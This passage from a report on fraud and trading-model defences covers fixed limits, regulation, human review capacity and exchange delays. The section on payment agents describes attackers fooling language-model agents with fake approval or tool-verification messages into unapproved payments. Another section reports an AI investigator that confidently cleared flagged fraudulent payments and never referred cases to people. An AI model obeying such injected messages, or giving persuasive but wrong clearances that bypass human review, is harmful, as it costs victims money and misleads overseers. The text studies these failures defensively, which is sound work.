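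In trading, major news usually affects many shares and every data feed at once, so a model that fails on only one share or one broker's feed deserves a closer look. After the market closes, the firm can remove suspicious orders from its recordings and run the model again. If the errors disappear, those orders caused them. Whoever placed the orders may still have acted honestly, because the model is supposed to react to large orders. To establish intent, someone has to check whether the same trader repeatedly profited from the model's reaction, and usually only the exchange or a regulator has the data to do so.

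A firm can limit its losses by trading less or tightening its payment rules before it knows whether the market has changed or an attacker has been feeding the model false orders. The cause matters more when the firm repairs the model. If the market has changed, retraining on the latest data is the obvious remedy. If an attacker is responsible, the latest data include the false orders, and retraining without removing or correctly labelling them could build the attacker's pattern into the next model.

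## Fixed limits and automatic stops

A firm can use fixed rules to limit its losses before it knows the cause of a problem. Before the firm sends an order, a short program checks it against limits people set in advance, such as the largest allowed order or total position, and blocks it if it exceeds one. The program doesn't examine the model's inputs or repeat its forecast.

### Why fixed rules are fast

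To check an order's size, the program compares two numbers that it already holds. An FPGA can check several limits at the same time. At 300 million steps a second, a ten-step check would take about 33 nanoseconds, not counting the time needed to move the order's data to the check. That time is less than 1 percent of the usual winning margin in the London races. The simplest detector that Devos and colleagues timed took roughly 500 to 1,300 times as long.

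The table shows the most common checks on orders.

| Check | What the program compares with a limit | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | distance from the current market price | an offer of $90 for a $9 share | slightly bad prices |
| Size | shares or money in one order | an order with three extra zeros | many small orders |
| Exposure | total position, including unfilled orders | a program that keeps buying | repeated buying and selling at a loss |
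| Message rate | messages sent in a short period | a program stuck in a loop | a few harmful orders |

The exposure check has to include orders that haven't traded yet. For purchases, the rule is

shares held + unfilled buy orders + new order ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares. A firm holds 6,000, has unfilled orders for 3,000 and wants to order another 2,000. The total would be 11,000, so the program blocks the order. If it ignored the unfilled orders, it would count only 8,000 and let the order through.

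A firm that trades from several servers needs a total across all of them, and collecting it could take longer than the check itself. The firm can instead give each server a fixed part of the limit. A busy server may then use up its part while others still have some of theirs left.

A price check also depends on a correct market price. If a dishonest broker alters the only price feed, as in one of the attacks Nehemya and colleagues considered, the model and the check both use the false price. Without a second source, the check would miss even a large manipulation.

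Fake orders like those in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments could lead a model to place orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices. Fixed limits could cap the loss, even though they wouldn't detect the deception. If each bad trade costs $50 and the program stops after 200 trades, the firm loses $10,000 before someone has to investigate. Firms can also stop a strategy when its losses reach a set amount. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) includes such loss limits among the risk controls for trading systems built on language models.

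### What American and European rules require

Regulators require all firms to run basic limit checks, so no firm can gain time on its rivals by leaving them out. Firms can still compete to run the checks faster.

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires their systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

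The broker must control these financial checks itself, so a customer can't switch them off to save time. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule sets no deadline in seconds for alerts and doesn't mention a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders in an emergency.

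*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed. Firms must block orders with extreme prices, values or sizes and limit the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated trades, a strategy must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must limit its positions and the number of instruments and trading venues it can use.

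The regulation requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on every venue. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without withdrawing the others. While the firm is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch for disorderly trading. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Every year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

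The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade checks at all ten firms it examined. Many firms ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. But at some firms, nobody had clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges, began making trades that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update.

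A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated it. The function originally counted completed trades so that it could stop when it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. When the function started again, it kept sending orders without checking whether the original order had already been filled.

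In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned the disabled function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

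Knight checked orders entering the router but had no adequate checks on those leaving it, such as a comparison of the two. Another part of its software recorded the customers' orders as complete but didn't send that information to the router. A price limit existed, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic block could have prevented almost all of the loss. Instead, Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

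Knight also had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $170,000 per second of trading. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds that EU rules now allow before an alert, and another $10 million for each minute that staff then took to respond. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The controls that Knight lacked would also limit the losses from a trading model fooled by an attacker, although no attacker caused this failure.

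### Hard and soft blocks

Some limits worked and others failed during a brief crash in Nordic share markets on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in pieces, and it sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest.

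British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of its alerts, and that no limit had rejected the whole order. The case shows why a firm needs to check the whole order before a program splits it, because each small piece may look normal.

This crash prompted ESMA and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that practices varied and weren't always robust (ESMA, 2026). ESMA's resulting briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader can't override a hard block or avoid it by splitting the order. Any change to its limits requires a review involving risk and compliance staff.

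A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends that the trader should have to dismiss the warning actively, for example by entering the order again. That can catch a typing mistake in a large order, but a program that competes for trades in microseconds can't wait for a person to respond, so it has to rely on hard blocks in the decision path and alerts outside it.

The briefing is not binding and covers AI only briefly. It notes that AI-based trading is currently outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, but warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change. It lists retraining among the reasons to consider new tests. Fixed limits still cap the size of the model's orders even if retraining has unexpected effects.

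### Trading halts

An exchange can stop trading for everyone, either in one share or across the market. In the United States, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. For an individual share, exchanges prevent trades outside a band around its recent average price, typically 5 percent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

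When a firm stops its own program, its rivals can keep trading and prices keep moving while it investigates. During a trading halt, nobody can trade, so the firm can run slow checks without losing trades to faster rivals. However, halts are rare, unlike the deliberate delays that some exchanges apply to every order.

An exchange usually bases a halt on market prices and doesn't know how much each firm can afford to lose. A firm may suffer a ruinous loss while prices stay within their bands. If an attacker alters only the prices one trader receives, the exchange sees nothing unusual. A firm therefore needs its own stop, based on its positions, losses and orders.

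A firm can still learn from a halt that its program is causing trouble. The EU requires firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert when one of their algorithms triggers a halt. The separate rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, also require real-time alerts within five seconds.

### Limits on payments

Payment companies similarly limit the size of each payment and how much or how often a customer can pay. European rules let banks skip proof of identity for contactless payments of up to €50. The bank must ask for proof again after €150 in total or five payments in a row, depending on which limit it uses. A thief with a stolen card can therefore spend at most a few hundred euros this way before needing the PIN.

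The EU's law on instant payments also requires banks to let customers set a limit on these transfers, either per payment or per day. Suppose a customer sets a daily limit of $2,000 and a thief plans ten transfers of $1,000. Even if the fraud model accepts every transfer, the thief can send only two on the first day. But a thief who controls the account may try to raise the limit first, so the bank has to protect that setting as carefully as the payments.

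Fixed limits are easy to discover. A thief can find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within about a dollar in ten attempts by halving the remaining range each time. But knowing the limit doesn't help the thief send more than it allows. In contrast, a thief who learns how a fraud model responds may be able to disguise a payment of any size.

Frequency limits, such as five attempts per card per hour, can stop a thief from quickly testing many amounts or shops if the company's count is up to date. But a patient thief can spread payments over several days, cards or accounts.

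### Permission checks for AI agents

Some companies now give payment tools to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. An attacker can try to fool the agent with ordinary language, for instance by claiming that the owner has approved a transfer.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a separate permission check for language-model agents that make payments. The company lists what the agent may do, whom it may pay and how much. When the agent requests a payment, a program compares the request with this list and refuses anything outside it. It also refuses the payment if the permission service is unavailable. The language model has no part in this decision, so persuading the model isn't enough to get a forbidden payment approved.

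The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, with a p99 latency of 71 to 77 milliseconds, not counting the network trip. Applying the rules took only about 15 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent looking up the agent's permissions, signing a record of the decision and handling the web request. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a separate Python program.

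*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested such a check with 14 language models in a simulated bank, replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest with prize money. In the settings that allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models paid an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

Attackers caused 112 of the 140 forbidden payments with a fake message that appeared to show that another tool had already verified the recipient. Some of the models accepted the message, but the permission check depended only on the recipient's address, not on the conversation.

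The agents took a median of 8.2 to 66.8 seconds per run, depending on the model and the length of the conversation, so a 53-millisecond check would add less than 1 percent to the run time. The same check would use about a fifth of Ant International's 250-millisecond limit for a card payment, but the agent's owner can finish the check before the payment reaches a company like Ant.

All of the requests came from attacks, yet the check allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers it examined in these settings because they obeyed the rules. The zero in the results therefore doesn't mean that every approved payment was legitimate. An attacker could also succeed by persuading an agent to pay an approved supplier for a false invoice. Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version can miss a large transfer split into several permitted ones, and describes a draft version that would track totals over time.

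The benchmark also contained no ordinary customers, so it can't measure how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, so other researchers would need to test it with normal business payments as well as attacks.

### When stopping causes harm

In trading, an automatic stop can leave a firm with a risk that its next order would have removed. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell futures immediately to hedge against a fall in prices. If a stop blocks the futures sale and the market falls by 1 percent, the firm loses $100,000. A kill switch doesn't help, because it cancels waiting orders but leaves the firm with the shares it has already bought.

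The firm can reduce this risk by blocking only orders that increase its exposure. To do this, it needs a correct total of its positions across all markets, because a program that checks only the futures account may count a sale of futures as a new risk even when it offsets a position elsewhere. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where their unwanted positions had come from, so they would have struggled to decide which orders to allow.

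EU rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and to have another way of managing its orders and positions. A firm can also override its limits to send a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. An override may help with a slow-moving position, but prices could change a great deal before the approval arrives.

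The EU's limit on messages covers cancellations as well as new orders, so a market maker that reaches it may be unable to withdraw offers at old prices. A rival could try to cause this by sending many small orders that make the firm keep adjusting its own. The firm can reserve part of its message allowance for cancellations, or stop sending new orders well before it reaches the limit.

In payments, a stop that covers too many customers can cost more than the attack. In the earlier example of six successful frauds a minute at $50 each, the company would lose $18,000 in an hour. If it handled a million payments a day and stopped them all for that hour, it would block almost 42,000. If each genuine payment blocked cost the company 50 cents, the stop would cost about $21,000, not counting the loss from customers who never return.

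If the attack affects only one shop or one type of card, blocking only those payments would cost far less than stopping every payment. The company could also lower the limit on payment amounts. But it can take these narrower measures quickly only if its software already supports them and its staff have permission to use them.

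## What human reviewers can and cannot do

A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, such as a light turning on. Ant International's whole fraud check must finish within that time. The usual winning margin in the London share races was at least 25,000 times shorter.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, timed three professional fraud analysts as they reviewed online purchases. Even with a model's score, the analysts took an average of 51 seconds per purchase, including an allowance for cases they passed to a senior colleague. An instant transfer in euros has to arrive within ten seconds. People therefore can't approve each fast decision, but they can set limits in advance, stop a system that goes wrong and review payments that can wait.

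### Review queues and staffing

The online retailer in that experiment gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves purchases that score below 500, which make up 82.1 percent of the total, and declines those above 617, another 3.2 percent. The rest go to an analyst, who can allow the purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. An online shop has time for this review because it hasn't sent the goods yet, whereas a customer at a till expects an answer within seconds.

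The number of analysts a company needs is

payments per day × share reviewed × time per review / productive time per analyst per day.

Suppose a company handles a million payments a day and sends 0.5 percent of them to analysts, who each have six productive hours a day. The 5,000 reviews would take:

| Time per review | Total time per day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 seconds | 71 hours | 12 |
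| 6 minutes | 500 hours | 84 |
| 20 minutes | 1,667 hours | 278 |

These are minimums because they leave no spare capacity for busy periods. If the company reviewed 15 percent of its payments, about the same share as the retailer does, it would need 355 analysts even at 51 seconds per review.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) makes a similar calculation, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. A machine-learning model that raised about 255 alerts a day would need about 14 analysts. The fixed rules it was compared with would raise about 533,000 and need almost 30,000 analysts.

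A company with a fixed number of analysts has to set its alert threshold so that they can keep up with the alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank raises an alert only when a case scores at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

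In live use, the analysts confirmed 89 percent of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61 percent under the bank's older rules. But in a test on past cases, about one in five known mules scored below the threshold. The true share of mules missed could be higher, because the test covered only cases that analysts had reviewed. With more analysts, the bank could lower the threshold and catch some of the mules it now misses.

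### When the queue fills up

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst had dealt with the transfer by then, it went through. When the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52 percent of alerts expired before anyone finished reviewing them. When it scheduled the same number of hours to match the daily pattern of alerts, only 2 percent expired. With half the team, 77 percent expired even on the matched schedule.

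The researchers fitted the simulation to the central bank's statistics on recovered money, but they had to assume how long reviews take and how accurate analysts are, so a real bank's percentages could be quite different. Still, a bank can easily try matching analysts' shifts to alerts, because it requires no extra hours or better model.

A time limit on holding payments also limits how many alerts can usefully wait:

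longest useful queue = reviews per hour × holding time in hours.

Suppose a team can review 200 alerts an hour and normally receives 150. If the bank can hold payments for half an hour, the team can clear a queue of at most 100 alerts before the holds run out. An attacker who adds 150 suspicious payments an hour makes the queue grow by 100 alerts an hour, so it reaches that limit after one hour. From then on, about a third of all alerts expire without a review.

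If the bank lets payments through when the time for review runs out, an attacker can hide real thefts among decoy payments. If the bank declines them instead, the attacker can disrupt genuine customers' payments. The decoys can be for tiny amounts, so reviewing the largest payments first would help.

A rise in ordinary fraud can overwhelm a team in the same way. Zeimarani and colleagues raised the fraud rate to five times its normal level without adding analysts or changing the alert rules. Each rule they tested then stopped only 9 to 16 percent of the stolen money from leaving the victims' accounts, compared with almost 60 percent for the best rule at the normal fraud rate.

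A faulty update can fill the queue without an attacker. The software conversion that Abolfadl tested raised the number of alerts by 12 percent. A team busy 80 percent of the time could absorb that increase and would then be busy about 90 percent of the time. A team already busy 90 percent of the time would receive slightly more alerts than it could review, and its queue would grow until someone noticed.

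Slow reviews also affect honest customers. In a survey of 150 American executives for PYMNTS's *Fast Money Needs Faster Fraud Checks*, 71 percent named manual-review bottlenecks as a leading cause of delayed or wrongly declined payments. The figure reflects the executives' impressions rather than measured delays.

### Choosing which cases people see

The simplest approach is to send analysts the payments the model is least sure about. But a review is worthwhile only if the analyst is likely to judge the payment better than the model would. Researchers who study "learning to defer" try to predict when that is the case.

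*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses two models. One estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, and the other estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then divides the cases between the first model and the analysts to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving anyone more work than they can handle.

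The workload limits affect which analyst should get which case. Suppose one analyst is right about 95 percent of stolen-account cases and 90 percent of scams, while a colleague is right about 90 and 60 percent. They have one case of each kind, and each has time for only one. The pair will make 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions on average if the better analyst takes the stolen-account case, but 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 if she takes the scam. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the best analyst should take the cases that others are most likely to get wrong.

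In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, the method of Alves and colleagues lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent. Researchers use simulated analysts because few public datasets record several people's judgements. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a dataset with 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. The researchers chose the patterns in the simulated analysts' errors, and real people's errors may be harder to predict. A company would also struggle to collect the data to train such a system, because it cannot tell from a declined purchase whether the analyst was right to decline it.

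Newer methods also account for changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how people's accuracy improves with practice and then falls as they tire. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) penalises a review more heavily when many cases are already waiting.

Zeimarani and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind, which raises the alert threshold as the queue grows. With half the team, only 12 percent of its alerts expired, compared with 77 percent for a rule with fixed thresholds. Yet victims lost about the same share of the money at risk under both rules (31 and 32 percent). With the full team, losses were only 12 percent under the fixed rule, compared with 22 percent under the other, because the fixed rule also blocked the riskiest payments without a review. A threshold that follows the queue therefore seems most useful when a company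 is short of staff.

Companies also need analysts for the random audits that show whether automatic decisions are still safe. On one of the three datasets Deng used, the system decided 81 percent of cases automatically, but people still had to examine 43 percent of all cases. More than half of that work was auditing decisions the system had already made.

### How accurate reviewers are

The three analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues timed had already taken part in an experiment at the same retailer, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). Both experiments tested whether seeing the model's score helped the analysts, and the results were opposite.

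| Experiment | Score shown | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | no | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Jesus and colleagues | yes | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | no | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | yes | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |

Jesus and colleagues used 200 purchases for each of these conditions and deliberately set the fraud rate at 50 percent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 and kept the real 15 percent fraud rate for purchases sent to review. They also let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague and assumed that this colleague was always right.

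The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of what reviewers contribute. In the later experiment, the professionals caught about half the fraud, yet they were right less often than an analyst who approved every purchase would have been (85 percent of the time). The purchases were ones the model was unsure about, so they were probably harder than average to judge. The score helped analysts turn away fewer genuine customers, but it did not help them catch more fraud, and the estimated revenue lost to wrong decisions hardly changed.

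Most of the 28 seconds saved came from the analysts passing on fewer cases, because each case passed on counted as ten extra minutes. Practice may also have helped, since the analysts always worked without the score first. When the researchers added a list of the features behind each score, reviews took 58 to 67 seconds and were no more accurate, although the analysts felt more confident.

People may also follow a score when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. It cites *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted greenhouse-gas figures from company reports using suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Fraud analysts have more training, but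 they also work under time pressure. An attacker who lowers a payment's score may therefore mislead the reviewer as well as the model.

A company could hide the score until the analyst has made a first judgement. If reviews then took 79 seconds instead of 51, the company in the staffing example would need 19 analysts instead of 12. It could also hide the score for only a sample of cases and check how often the analysts' decisions change.

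### Language models that prepare cases

At OCBC, a language model writes a short summary of each alert, based on the ten features that most influenced the fraud score. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 20 confirmed money-mule cases. The model the bank chose took 5.7 seconds per alert and scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The slowest took 40.4 seconds and scored 2.55. None would fit into Ant International's 250 milliseconds, but even the slowest would need just over an hour of computing time a week to summarise 100 cases.

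The models often exaggerated how much a feature had influenced the score, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out. The bank's analysts said the summaries made it easier to judge alerts, but the study didn't measure whether they worked faster or made fewer mistakes. Because all 20 test cases were real money mules, the study also doesn't show whether a summary might make an innocent customer look guilty.

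A language model can also investigate a case and recommend a decision. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional classifier had found difficult. The language model could look up the payment details, the classifier's score, links between accounts and similar past cases. It was right 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud.

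The language model overruled the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment that the classifier had flagged, and six of those payments were fraudulent. It gave a coherent reason each time, usually that the payment resembled a genuine one, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations could easily have agreed. It could have referred cases to a person but never did. The gap in accuracy between the two methods was only four cases, which could be due to chance, and the language model dated from 2024, so newer models may do better.

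*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None gave a clear time per decision, a cost in dollars or evidence of how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. A company that wants to shorten its queue with a language model therefore has to measure these itself, along with how often analysts accept a wrong recommendation.

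### What trading supervisors can do

People who supervise a trading program mostly watch totals, such as its positions, losses and message rate, and signs of trouble, such as rejected orders or a stopped data feed. EU rules allow up to five seconds for an alert to reach them. If an alert takes the full five seconds and the supervisor needs another 25 to understand it and stop the program, a faulty program sending 100 orders a second will have sent 3,000. The fixed limits have to keep the loss tolerable until the program is stopped.

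Supervisors have more time before and after trading than during it. They can decide which strategies may run, lower position limits before a central-bank announcement, and study unusual losses after the market closes. During the day, they can reduce a program's limits or use its kill switch. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires that compliance staff have access to the kill switch or can contact someone who does.

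In slower trading, a person can approve each large order before a program splits it into pieces. This approval is useful only if the person examines the order rather than clicking past the warnings, as the Citigroup trader was able to do.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

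Article 22 doesn't require a person to approve each decision in advance. A bank can decline a payment in milliseconds and offer a human review afterwards. One declined purchase may not be significant enough for the article to apply, but a frozen account could be. A program's decision to buy shares generally falls outside the article because it isn't a decision about an individual.

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the model's decisions. European data-protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A similar question could arise if reviewers almost always follow a fraud score.

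The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Trading isn't on its list of high-risk uses either. A bank that used one model for both fraud detection and lending would still have to meet the oversight requirement for its lending decisions.

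The Act originally set this oversight duty to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The duty does not cover systems that only detect fraud or trade shares. Trading firms must instead follow the monitoring rules for algorithmic trading, and payment companies must follow the GDPR.

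### Is oversight at these speeds only nominal?

Critics of such rules can argue that human oversight of fast decisions is mainly nominal. The supervisor sees a trade only after it has happened, and the reviewer sees a tiny share of payments and may just follow the score. Either could be blamed for a decision they had no real chance to change.

Defenders reply that people should oversee the system's design and limits rather than its individual decisions. People can take days to decide which payments to hold, how much a program may lose and what happens when the review queue is full, and those choices then apply to every decision. An automatic block at a limit people had set in advance would have protected Knight Capital far better than staff watching a screen did.

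This works only if those people have enough information and authority to change the limits. A limit so high that it never blocks anything is no better than a reviewer who approves everything. A company can test both kinds of oversight by placing known frauds in the review queue and timing how long staff take to stop a trading program in a drill.

Even good limits don't correct mistakes about individual customers. When the model wrongly declines a payment, an analyst has to review the case afterwards, which leaves analysts less time to review new alerts.

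## Slowing the transaction down on purpose

Exchanges and lawmakers can change their rules to allow time for checks, and some have done so. An analyst can stop a suspicious payment only if the rules let the bank hold it. Trading firms that run slow checks will lose races unless the exchange stops rewarding the first order to arrive.

### IEX's 350 microseconds

The American share exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending it through about 60 kilometres of coiled optical fibre. This speed bump protects pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges:

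1. The price of a share rises on another exchange.
2. A fast firm sees the change and sends IEX an order to buy at the old price.
3. While that order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new price by a direct route and updates its pegged orders.
4. The fast firm's order arrives and finds that the old price has gone.

The speed bump gives a trading firm's own model no extra time. It delays all incoming orders equally, so if a firm spends 50 microseconds on a check, its order still arrives 50 microseconds after one from a rival that skipped the check. The same delay applies to a market maker's cancellations.

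The exchange does gain time, and IEX uses some of it to run a small model of its own. The model uses other exchanges' prices to predict whether the price is about to move, and when it predicts a move, some types of order become harder to trade against. Traders who use these orders get a defence that they don't have to run themselves. But IEX publishes the model's formula in its rulebook, so anyone who wants to trigger the model has the knowledge of a white-box attacker.

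American rules generally require brokers and other exchanges to respect an exchange's best displayed price only if they can trade at it immediately. The SEC decided in 2016 that a delay as short as IEX's was too small to matter for this requirement, but an exchange that delayed orders by tens of milliseconds to give models more time could lose this price protection. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

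### Delaying only some orders

An exchange can instead delay only the orders that would trade at once, and let market makers cancel without waiting. A market maker can then spend up to

delay + rival's response time − market maker's response time

on a check and still withdraw an old offer in time. If the delay is 1,000 microseconds, the rival responds in 30 and the market maker in 40, that leaves 990 microseconds. The simplest detector that Devos and colleagues timed would fit more than 20 times over. Firms that want to buy the same shares still have to race each other, so they gain no time.

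The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, lasting one to three milliseconds. One group of academics found that the delay raised trading costs on Canada's other exchanges, while researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate.

Critics object that market makers can display attractive prices and withdraw them when someone tries to trade. In 2020, the SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay proposed by the exchange Cboe EDGA, because the exchange hadn't shown that the rule would treat traders fairly. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed-bump proposals from 2015 to 2019 and find that regulators don't broadly agree on which rules are appropriate.

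A random delay makes speed less decisive without favouring market makers. Suppose an exchange delays each order by a random time between 0 and R, and one firm is x slower than its only rival. The slower firm wins with probability

½ × (1 − x / R)².

With R = 1,000 microseconds and a 50-microsecond check, the firm wins 45 percent of the races. Without the random delay, it would lose every one. However, a firm could send ten copies of its order and benefit from the shortest of ten delays, so the exchange would have to limit or charge for copies.

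### Frequent batch auctions

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at a single price instead of processing them one at a time. Orders that arrive early in the interval gain no advantage.

Suppose the trader is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.01. In a batch auction, the trader has until the end of the interval to cancel. If the trader does nothing, the fast firms have to compete on price. If one bids £10.008 and another £10.009, each for all 1,000 shares, the trader sells at £10.009, because at £10.008 the two firms want 2,000 shares between them, while at £10.009 only one still wants to buy. The trader misses out on £1, compared with £10 in an ordinary race.

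This design does give a model time. If a check slows a firm by c and each interval lasts T, the firm is at a disadvantage only when news arrives so near the end of the interval that the firm misses an auction its rivals can still reach. That happens in a share c / T of cases. With 100-millisecond intervals, the share is 1 percent for a one-millisecond detector and 47 percent for a model as slow as Ant International's, which takes about 47 milliseconds.

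Batching can also weaken attacks with fake orders. If the exchange hides orders until it matches them, a fake order cancelled before then misleads nobody, and one left in place may trade. But some exchanges publish an expected price while they collect orders, as Cboe does in its European periodic auctions, which last up to 100 milliseconds. This price gives manipulators a new target, because they can move it with a large order that they cancel just before the auction ends. A firm's model would, however, have time to check for this.

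Most of the evidence on costs comes from calculation. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost traders 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races. Those traders pay a little over 3 basis points in total to trade immediately, so ending the races would cut that cost by 17 percent if market makers passed on the whole saving. Slower market makers would probably benefit most, since firms outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the orders that others traded against in races but did only about 20 percent of the trading against such orders.

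Opponents argue that auctions make traders wait without knowing whether they will trade. A market maker might also have to wait for the next auction to hedge a position. A single exchange that switches to auctions has to compete with others that trade continuously. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

### Holding only the suspicious payments

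Payments don't need a common clock, because a bank can hold a transfer without giving a faster bank an advantage. In a selective delay, a fast model or a fixed rule picks out risky transfers to hold, while most transfers go through at once. The bank then has time to use almost any defence described so far on the held transfers. A 30-minute hold could fit the 4.7-second check with 100 noisy copies, a language model's analysis and a phone call to the customer.

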